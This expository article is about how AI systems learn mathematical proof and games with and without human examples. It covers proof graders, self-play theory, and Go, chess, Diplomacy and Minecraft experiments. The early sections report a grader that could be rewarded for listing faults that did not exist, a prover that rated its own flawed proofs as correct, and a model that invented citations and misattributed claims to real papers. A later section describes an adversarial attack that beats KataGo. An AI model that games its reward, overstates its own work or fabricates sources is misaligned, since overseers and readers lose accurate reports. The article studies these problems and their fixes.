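A model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A grading model was trained with reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

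Under this reward, the grader could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it reported did not exist. The team therefore used more expert scores to train a second grader to judge whether the faults in the first grader's report were real and justified its score. Adding the second grader's score to the reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second grader itself, without making the first grader's scores less accurate.

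The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade its own work, because without special training it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. If a response had the right format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the grader's score for the proof and $R_{\text{self}}$ measures the accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly identifies its faults and nothing if the model rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model can therefore gain by finding and repairing errors before it submits.

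As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second grader to confirm any faults. In the last two rounds of training, the labels produced this way replaced human scoring entirely. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded both sets of proofs.

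Graders of this kind can still all make the same mistake. NVIDIA's system, which Moshkov and colleagues entered officially in the 2026 IMO, accepted a proof during its search only if all 16 judgments from two models gave it full marks. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its own graders estimated about 32 points, as did a separate panel of models that graded the proofs after the contest. Both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders awarded one point each. More judgments from similar models may not catch such errors.

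### Consulting the literature

A language model can also use human mathematics while it is running, without any change to its weights. The model writes a search query, a program runs the search, and the text it finds is added to the model's input. This can greatly improve answers about facts the model has not memorized. A small version of Olmo 3 correctly answered 3.3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from memory and 79.2% with search and browsing.

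Research mathematics depends on human writing more than contests do. An olympiad problem needs only standard school theorems, while a research argument may cite specialized results that appear in very few training documents. Feng and colleagues built Aletheia, a research system based on Gemini Deep Think. One part of the system writes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it. They repeat this until the checker approves the solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

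Without search, the underlying model often invented references. In one answer about knot theory, it based its proof on a numbered theorem from a nonexistent paper, for which it gave a journal, volume and page numbers. Internet access alone did not solve the problem. After extensive training in using search, the model produced far fewer fictitious titles and authors, but it sometimes attributed false claims to real papers. For example, it cited a 1976 paper by Janos Galambos for a "classical result" about prime factors that the paper does not contain. Such errors are harder to catch than invented titles because someone has to read the paper to find them.

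## What theory says about when self-play works

Language models learn human habits along with human knowledge. A system that learns only by self-play isn't exposed to those habits, and game theorists have worked out when it needs them.

### Two players with opposed interests

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, which may include random choices. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least their average equilibrium result against any opponent. Let *v* be the first player's average result at the equilibrium. The second player cannot gain by switching strategy, so no switch can push the first player's average below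 *v*.

A strategy with the best possible guarantee of this kind is called a minimax strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, it is to choose each option with probability one third, which gives an average score of zero whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has minimax strategies. They depend only on the rules, so a program that finds one doesn't need to know how people play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this type, given enough computation and memory.

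However, not every form of self-play reaches an equilibrium. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, point out that common rules for choosing training opponents can fail to converge even in the simplest games. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges in zero-sum games of perfect information but can cycle between strategies in games with hidden information, such as poker. With some algorithms, the latest strategy may keep changing, but the average of all strategies so far approaches an equilibrium. Convergence proofs also tend to assume that training visits every position repeatedly, which no program can do in Go. They show that a program like AlphaZero could reach an equilibrium in principle, but they don't guarantee that the one DeepMind trained did.

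### Partners and conventions

The safety argument fails when players share goals, because a change by one player can then hurt both. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. One pair that trains together may settle on *a* and another on *b*. Both outcomes are equilibria, but a player from the first pair scores nothing with a player from the second. If there were ten choices and training were equally likely to settle on any of them, players from separate runs would fail to match nine times out of ten.

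Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found the same problem in a traffic simulation, where ten agents had to reach their destinations on a grid. Agents learned to drive on one side of the road in some training runs and on the other side in others. They did well with their training partners and worse with agents that used the opposite side. The remedy was to add to the training a few recorded actions from the group that a new agent would join. There were too few recordings to teach driving by imitation, but usually enough for self-play to arrive at the group's convention. More self-play could not have replaced them, because both conventions work equally well in training.

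Language is an extreme case, since agents learning from scratch to communicate in a cooperative game would almost certainly not end up speaking English, as Bakhtin and colleagues note. Self-play agents for Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, have done well with copies of themselves but badly with humanlike players.

A third player can also remove the guarantee, even if the points still sum to zero. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, players 1 and 2 can attack each other or player 0, who can defend or relax. If player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, everyone scores zero and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Player 1, for example, would win a point by attacking player 0 but lose one to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 while player 0 relaxes, each wins a point and player 0 loses two.

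The guarantee still holds approximately for games that nearly split into separate two-player contests, as long as an equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium in each contest. Experiments suggest that self-play in a small version of poker settles into a part of the game with roughly this structure. This may explain why self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker without any theoretical guarantee.

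### Cycles and the spinning top

Rock-paper-scissors also shows how self-play can continue forever without progress. A program that always trains to beat its latest version can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with each version beating the one before it. Elo ratings cannot show this kind of cycle because they give each player a single number.

AlphaZero improved even though it trained only against its latest version. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture all the strategies for a game as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything. It is very wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play.

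Czarnecki and colleagues proved that long cycles exist. Two Go players could use their early moves as a code to announce identity numbers, look up the pair in a table, and then play so that the listed player wins. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of code, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, although no person would play this way. The narrowing toward the top is a hypothesis, which the team tested by experiment.

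The width of the spinning top determines how many different opponents training needs. In a simplified model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces a member with a new strategy that beats all the current members. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process reaches the best strategies if the population is at least as large as the highest layer that any member occupies. If every member is still below the widest layer, the population must be as large as that layer. This works because a new strategy can never come from a layer below the best member's, and once the population contains a whole layer, the new strategy must come from a higher layer. A population of one can cycle through rock, paper and scissors, but only a strategy from a higher layer can beat a population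 that contains all three.

On this account, a program that starts by imitating people needs fewer kinds of opponent because it begins high on the spinning top. Tree search has a similar effect, which may be why AlphaZero could train against a single opponent. The StarCraft program AlphaStar started from human games but still trained against a large league of rivals. Nobody can use the condition to choose a population size in advance, because measuring the layers requires going through the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

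The team tested the hypothesis on nine games, with about 1,000 players for each. Most of these players were search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. A simple training procedure kept cycling when the population was small. Above a critical size, it reached the best player in almost all the experiments. Some games invented for research behaved differently. In the Disc game, no population size prevented cycling. In Blotto, the number of strategies a player has to mix grows with skill. *JiangJun* (2023) later examined more than 10,000 records of real games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycling at middle ratings, as the hypothesis predicts.

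These samples are very small compared with the number of possible strategies, which exceeds 10<sup>567</sup> even in tic-tac-toe. They contain mostly ordinary strategies, so they cannot rule out unusual ones that beat an otherwise strong program.

### What mathematics lacks

Most of this theory doesn't apply to theorem proving because theorem proving has no opponent. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) think self-play helps in games mainly by supplying problems of suitable difficulty. A prover stuck on a hard statement has no such source of problems.

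A proof step also has infinitely many options. To prove that an even prime exists, for example, a prover has to name one, and any number is a legal candidate. Writing proofs one character at a time limits each choice to a finite set of characters, but *Peano* (2022) points out that an untrained program then has virtually no chance of producing a valid proof. *Peano* instead provides an environment where every choice is a complete, valid step. Its designers thus supplied by hand some of the guidance that other systems take from human proofs.

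A failed proof attempt is much harder to interpret than a lost game of Go. The statement may be false, it may have no proof from the given axioms, or the prover may have stopped too soon. Reaching a time limit doesn't show which explanation is right. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof.

Finally, the rules of a game define its goal, while mathematics contains endless true statements that nobody wants to prove. Lean accepts a proof of 7,429 + 1 = 7,430 just as it accepts a proof of a deep theorem. Human conventions partly determine which theorems are worth proving, although they don't affect whether a proof is correct. A system that sets its own problems can therefore end up working on ones that don't interest people, much as the traffic agents settled on the wrong side of the road.

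Theorem proving may not always lack an opponent. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) describes it as a game that a system could in principle learn by self-play. The paper leaves experiments to future work and warns that the game is much harder than Go or chess, because a phrase such as "for every number" covers an infinite domain.

### The arithmetic of exploration

These differences matter most at the start of training. If a theorem's proof has twenty steps, with ten plausible options at each and only one correct path, a random prover succeeds once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts on average. At a million attempts per second, that takes about 3 million years. A prover whose prior picks the right step half the time succeeds once in 2<sup>20</sup> attempts on average, or about a million, which takes about one second.

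Real theorems usually have more than one proof, which makes it easier to find one, but the difficulty still grows exponentially with proof length. Ten more steps multiply the random prover's search by 10 billion and the other prover's by about 1,000. Reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from until the first success.

A random Go player is as incompetent as a random theorem prover, but each game between random players ends with a winner, so AlphaZero could start without a prior. A theorem prover needs either a good prior, which human proofs can supply, or easier problems.

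Solving easier problems first reduces the search as much as a prior does. If the twenty-step proof divides into four lemmas of five steps each, random search needs about 100,000 attempts per lemma, or 400,000 in all. Combining the lemmas takes about 10,000 more attempts if each lemma counts as one of the ten options at its stage. But a person or a program has to propose the right lemmas.

### A theory of conjecturing and proving

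In mathematical self-play, a second program, the conjecturer, invents statements for the prover to prove. In June 2026, Chen and Li published the first theoretical analysis of such systems, *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a graph. A link between two theorems means that any prover of the type under study has similar success rates on both.

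Each round of their procedure trains the prover on a collection of theorems with known proofs. The conjecturer then picks a theorem from the collection and moves at random to one of its neighbors. If the prover succeeds on the neighbor often enough, the program records a checked proof and adds the neighbor to the next round's collection. The analysis rests on five assumptions:

- A starting collection of theorems with known proofs is available. Chen and Li suggest elementary-school problems.
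- Training works. For any collection with known proofs, the prover reaches a success rate of at least *p* on all but a fraction ε of it.
- Success rates on neighboring theorems differ by at most *p*/2.
- A procedure can list the neighbors of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and well connected. For some constant κ, at least 1/κ of the links from the theorems in any finite set lead outside the set.

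With *p* at 0.5, a theorem that the prover has mastered has neighbors with success rates of at least 0.25. Ten attempts at such a neighbor produce a proof 94% of the time, so known theorems lead to new ones. Chen and Li prove that if ε is below 1/(2κ²), then with high probability the number of theorems the prover has mastered by round *t*, written $|K_t|$, satisfies

$$|K_t| \ge C\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}$$

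where *C* depends on the starting collection and the graph. In a branching tree where every theorem has three neighbors, κ is 3 and the training error must stay below 1/18, or about 5.6%. With an error of 2%, the guaranteed number grows by 7.7% per round and doubles in nine or ten rounds. If the theorems instead formed a single line, any unbroken stretch would have only two links leading outside, however long it was. No value of κ would work, and the theorem would promise nothing.

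Nobody knows whether real mathematics resembles the tree or the line. The assumptions are also hard to satisfy together, because adding links improves the connections but makes it harder for all neighbors to be similar in difficulty. The theorem also assumes that training lets the prover master each new collection equally well, however advanced the theorems become, but a real network has limited capacity. Chen and Li's example of a class of provers is pretrained language models, so their theorem does not explain how a system could start from random weights, where the exploration problem is worst.

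### Artificial statements

Exponential growth could consist entirely of worthless theorems, such as longer and longer sums. Existing systems do drift this way. The conjecturer in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) tended to produce longer statements instead of deeper ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that without a separate judge of quality, over 80% of a conjecturer's statements eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", which made them complicated but not useful.

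Chen and Li propose to measure diversity by how much lies within reach of what the prover knows. They count the theorems within τ links of one that the prover has mastered, on the view that a prover could get to them with τ steps of reasoning. Two provers may know equally many theorems, but one whose knowledge is spread over several areas has more within reach. Since this count is hard to optimize directly, they use a substitute:

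$$\mathrm{Div}_\tau(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sum_x \mu_\tau(x)^2/\pi(x)}$$

Here μ is the distribution of training theorems, $\mu_\tau(x)$ is the probability of being at theorem *x* after drawing a training theorem and taking τ random steps, and π(*x*) is the long-run share of time that a random walk spends at *x*. In a graph of 1,000 theorems that the walk visits equally often, the measure is 0.01 if the steps are equally likely to end at any of 10 theorems and 0.5 if they are equally likely to end at any of 500. A high value guarantees that the steps can reach many theorems.

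The improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbors to maximize this measure. It gives less weight to neighbors that lead to the same places and more to those that lead elsewhere. Chen and Li analyze a graph made of tight clusters. If each theorem has 999 neighbors in its own cluster and 3 outside, a simple random walk leaves the cluster on 0.3% of its steps, while the improved conjecturer leaves on roughly three quarters.

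This addresses repetition but not importance, because a distant cluster may be as unimportant as the one the conjecturer left. The growth theorem also does not cover clustered graphs. Where it applies, any finite set of theorems already has many others within reach, so the diversity measure adds little. Chen and Li ran no experiments, and they list two further gaps: their conjecturer does not adapt to what is difficult for the current prover, and it cannot combine theorems, for example by joining "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to conjecture "X implies Z".

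The prover may also forget theorems from earlier rounds, because training controls its errors only on the current collection. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (Jiang, 2026) studies how much error the loop can tolerate when the prover forgets in the most damaging way the assumptions allow. The test case is a tree whose branching points are *L* links apart. Between branching points, both directions look the same, so a random conjecturer steps back as often as forward. When *L* is 100, a training error of about 0.002% is enough to stop growth.

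A conjecturer that remembers where each theorem came from, and never goes straight back there, tolerates errors up to $1 - 2^{-1/L}$, or about 0.7% in this case. For large *L*, adjusting the random conjecturer to the prover's success rates does not close the gap if the conjecturer sees only a theorem's immediate surroundings. Jiang places simplified versions of several existing systems' scoring rules in this class. The result concerns one family of trees and a worst-case prover, so it does not predict that those systems will stall. It does imply that success rates alone cannot show which direction leads to new mathematics.

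## Experiments in games: training with and without human play

Games are the most direct way to test what human examples contribute, because researchers can train the same network with and without those examples and have the two versions play each other, as DeepMind did in Go.

### Go: one network, two kinds of data

The AlphaGo Zero paper compares two networks of identical design, one trained by self-play and the other trained to imitate amateur games from the online server KGS. Each network guided a search with 0.4 seconds per move. The imitation-trained player was stronger at first, but Silver and colleagues report that the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the crossing point of the published curves at about 20 hours and the eventual gap at about 500 Elo points, a lead that should give a player a score of about 95%.

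The stronger network was worse at predicting professionals' moves. The table shows how often each network ranked the professional's move first, and its squared error in predicting who won professional games. A network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25.

| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error on game results |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
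| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

These figures from the AlphaGo Zero paper show that the self-play network predicted game results more accurately than the human-trained network, although the paper's text states the opposite. The self-play network therefore disagreed with professionals on about half their moves but judged their positions more accurately than the human-trained network did.

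The experiment compares two complete training methods, so it cannot isolate the effect of where the moves came from. The imitation network's target for each position was the single move that a person chose, while the self-play network learned from the search's visit counts, which carry more information. DeepMind also gave the game result only a hundredth of the usual weight when training the imitation network, to keep that network from memorizing games. The experiment also did not test imitation followed by reinforcement learning, the combination that the first AlphaGo used.

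DeepMind also played AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 72 hours of training and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, using four of Google's specialized processors to AlphaGo Lee's 48. The score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network. In DeepMind's tests, a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A 1,200-point lead alone would predict about 999 wins in 1,000 games.

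AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, beat Master 89–11. Starting from human play evidently gave Master no lasting advantage. It may even have hurt, but Master also kept hand-crafted features and random playouts, and DeepMind did not test these differences separately.

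Programs trained by self-play rediscovered much of what people already knew. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences, called joseki. After 10 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence began with a weak move. After 47 hours, it was one that professionals often play, and the program later switched to a variation that was new to Go. AlphaZero found all 12 of the most popular human chess openings. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other. Since the programs had no human games to copy, this overlap suggests that the shared openings are good as well as customary.

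The result in Go does not depend on DeepMind's computing budget or on search during training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, which started from random weights, trained without looking ahead, and reached roughly the strength of AlphaGo after five months on seven graphics processors.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In chess, the opponent was Stockfish, whose human knowledge came from its programmers rather than from imitating human games. They had written a formula that evaluated positions using features such as king safety and pawn structure, and had tuned the weights partly by hand.

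In DeepMind's first match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, reported in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, and Stockfish ran 64 parallel threads with one gigabyte of hash memory, which stores positions it has already analyzed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the time controls and settings "rather strange" in a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. With a fixed minute per move, Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones. chess24 lists two further complaints, that the hash memory was too small and that the number of cores was unusual.

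The full paper, published a year later, reports a much more careful match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish used 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship it had won in 2016. According to ChessBase, it also had 32 gigabytes of hash memory and access to tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839. Its score of 57.5% implies a lead of about 50 Elo points, compared with about 100 in the first match. The critics were right that the first match had been a poor test, but AlphaZero won the more careful match too.

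Silver and colleagues then varied the conditions. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish, a version with a strong library of prepared openings, and the standard version when AlphaZero had only a tenth as much time. It won from every common human opening. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

Hardware remains the hardest condition to equalize, because Stockfish could not use AlphaZero's specialized chips and AlphaZero would have been very slow without them. DeepMind (2018) compares each of the four chips to a graphics card that anyone could buy. According to ChessBase, DeepMind published only 210 of the 1,000 games. Chess programmers still accepted the main lesson, and Stockfish's developers later replaced its hand-crafted evaluation with a neural network (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*).

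### StarCraft II: a game too large to explore

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, while seeing only part of the map. A game can require thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank with all three playable races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

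AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, which alone produced an agent better than about 84% of ranked players. It then improved through reinforcement learning against a league of rival agents. Human games still influenced this second stage. A penalty discouraged the policy from drifting far from the imitation policy, and the program rewarded the agent for following a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player had constructed buildings.

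DeepMind tested these uses of human data by removing them in a simplified setting with one map and one race. The agent without any human data was by far the weakest. Starting from the imitation policy improved performance, and the penalty and the human strategies each improved it further. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that human data was critical to good performance.

Exploration probably explains most of the difference from Go. To attack with an advanced unit, a player must first gather the right resources and construct several buildings in order, and most of these steps bring no benefit alone. Random play almost never completes such a chain, just as a random prover almost never completes a long proof. Human games also preserve unusual strategies that self-play might never find or might abandon too early. The test used much less training than the final agent received, so although it shows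 that human data helped greatly within a fixed amount of training, it doesn't show that learning from scratch would always fail.

Two other systems show that AI can learn complex games with hidden information without training on human games. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019 without learning from human games, but its designers wrote intermediate rewards, scripted some decisions and restricted the choice of characters. DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego, a two-player board game with hidden pieces, entirely by self-play and ranked among the top three players on the online platform Gravon in 2022.

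### Diplomacy: strong play that fits no human partner

Diplomacy is difficult both because players have a very large set of options and because they need one another's help. Seven players write orders for their armies and fleets at the same time, and a player can have more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of orders in a turn. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk to each other.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human games. A network proposes a short list of plausible orders for each player, and the program computes an approximate equilibrium among them. The program also tries variations outside the list and adds those that do better. The network then learns from the results, so its next proposals improve.

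DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it became strong among copies of itself but did badly alone against six agents whose training had started from human play. One of those agents also did badly alone against six copies of DORA. Neither kind of agent was simply stronger, which is what we would expect if the two had learned different conventions.

The agent that followed, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a pull toward human habits. For each possible action *a*, let $u(a)$ be its expected score and $\tau(a)$ the probability that a policy trained on human games gives it. The method chooses the policy π that maximizes

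$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum measures how far π departs from human play, and λ sets the price of departing. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and a second action 10% of the time, and the second has an expected score 0.05 higher. When λ is 0.1, the agent chooses the second action about 15% of the time, close to the human rate. When λ is 0.01, it chooses it 94% of the time. But if people choose the second action only once in 10,000 games, the agent chooses it only about 1.5% of the time, even when λ is 0.01. The formula therefore lets the agent improve on human choices among familiar options, but the agent rarely adopts conventions that no person would recognize. During training, the program uses a range of λ values, so it can model other players as close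 to human while the agent departs further from human play to seek a better score.

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both versions averaged higher scores than any other player who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in an Elo ratings model. Neither pure imitation nor pure self-play had done as well with people.

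Later in 2022, Meta's Diplomacy team introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. Cicero played the full game, including conversation. Its language model had learned from internet text and about 13 million messages between human players. A planning module related to the one in Diplodocus chose its intended moves, and the language model wrote messages to match. In 40 games of an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the mean score of its human opponents and placed in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Cicero needed human data because its messages had to be in English.

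### Minecraft: human video or easier controls

An agent can play Minecraft alone, so the game can test exploration without also testing whether the agent knows other players' conventions. A common test is to obtain a diamond, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world. The player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and then find diamonds deep underground.

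OpenAI's system learned from people. Online videos show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. From these recordings, a network learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The researchers used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labeled play.

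After training a policy to imitate human players, OpenAI improved it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. The final agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Skilled players typically need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make one. A policy that started from random weights learned almost nothing from the same rewards. Because both policies used the same controls and rewards, this comparison is cleaner than most in the field, and it decisively favors human data.

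DreamerV3 complicates that conclusion because it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, using its own experience and no human video (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). Like MuZero, it learns a model that predicts the consequences of actions. It improves its policy by training on sequences of events that this model generates. DreamerV3 trained on a single graphics processor, while OpenAI used 720 to train its largest imitation policy.

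The two systems faced different tasks. DreamerV3 could craft an item with one action, while OpenAI's agent had to open a menu and drag ingredients with a mouse. Hafner and colleagues also shortened the time needed to break blocks, because an agent that acts partly at random will rarely hold down a button for hundreds of steps. DreamerV3 also only had to find a diamond. Both agents received rewards for intermediate items, which in effect told them the order of the steps. A better learning algorithm made worked examples unnecessary, but only with controls and rewards that people had chosen to help the agent. Hafner and two colleagues returned to human recordings for Dreamer 4, also in 2025. That agent used a mouse and keyboard, and it learned from the contractors' recordings how to obtain diamonds, without practicing in the game.

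### An amateur trick that beats superhuman Go programs

In Go, an outside opponent found a serious weakness that self-play had not removed. KataGo is a free program that learns mainly by an improved version of AlphaZero's method and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They kept KataGo's weights fixed, so the attacker could learn to exploit one particular opponent. The attacker's search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

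The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, although it was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs could beat the attacker easily. It won mainly by letting KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring around a smaller group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

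Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. People could also use it against other leading Go programs, so the weakness probably comes from something these programs have in common. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the three form a cycle. The spinning-top experiments could not rule out unusual strategies of this kind. A program at equilibrium could not lose in this way, so KataGo had not reached equilibrium despite its strength.

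Fixing the weakness has proved difficult. Tseng and colleagues (2024) examined three defenses in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* For the first, KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the ring position to its training. For the other two, the researchers trained a program through repeated rounds of attack and defense, and built another with a different type of network. These defenses stopped some known attacks, but a newly trained attacker beat the three programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

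Training on human games might not have helped, because ring-shaped groups are also rare in human play and a program that imitated people would have seen few of them. People can handle the position because they can count the group's remaining escape points, which works even for shapes they have never seen. KataGo's network apparently learned a shortcut that fails when a group closes into a loop.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

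If self-play finds ideas that people have missed, people should be able to learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's chess network, treating each concept as a direction in the lists of numbers the network computes for a position. For example, they compared positions along the line of play AlphaZero chose with positions along a worse line, and searched for a direction that separated the two.

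Most directions found this way would be useless to a person, so the researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the direction better than patterns from human games could.

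Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied similar positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves shown, and solved new puzzles. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the new puzzles than on the first ones. This is evidence that self-play produced chess knowledge that even the best players lacked and could partly learn from examples alone.

The evidence is limited because the study had only four participants and no comparison group that practiced on ordinary puzzles. Some of the grandmasters' gain may have come from getting used to the format or to AlphaZero's style. The concepts also had no names or verbal explanations, so it is hard to say exactly what the grandmasters learned.

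### Language models at the chessboard

General language models learn about chess from the game records, opening manuals and commentary in their training text, but few developers train them mainly to play. Saplin had models from the time of GPT-4o play 30 games each against a program that chose legal moves at random, and none of them won a game. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than 50 models, and the best could by then face a real chess engine at reduced strength. *ChessArena* (2026) found that none of 13 models could beat a bot that imitates human amateurs.

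The strongest models have since moved well beyond that level. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a chess tournament among models available in February 2026. The models received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and a model that proposed four illegal moves in a row lost the game. The ratings set the weakest model at zero, so they cannot be compared with human ratings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished first with 1325, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 1009 and GPT-5.2 at 933. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was a leading model for other work but had a rating of only 236, so skill at chess evidently does not follow automatically from general ability.

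In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues published estimates of language models' chess ratings on the scale used by the site Lichess. Each model could reason at length in text and played 32 games against engines of different strengths. The table compares the models with human players and with two systems that contain a neural network for chess.

| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2987 |
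| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

On these figures, the best general model tested is a strong amateur. It is about 270 points below a typical FIDE master, the lowest of the three titles in the table. With only 32 games, the statistical error is roughly 60 points or more, so the order of the top two general models is uncertain. Newer models may well be stronger.

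Occasional errors hold the general models back. Bhaskar and colleagues count a move as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided mistakes in 89.0% of 1,000 positions from human games. If errors are independent, a player with that rate has about a 1% chance of playing 40 moves without one. Queen avoided mistakes 97.1% of the time, which raises the chance to about 31%. The best models also did poorly on single positions at the end of 2025, when none reached 40% on 100 new problems in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025). The two best of five human players each solved 75% of a sample of 20.

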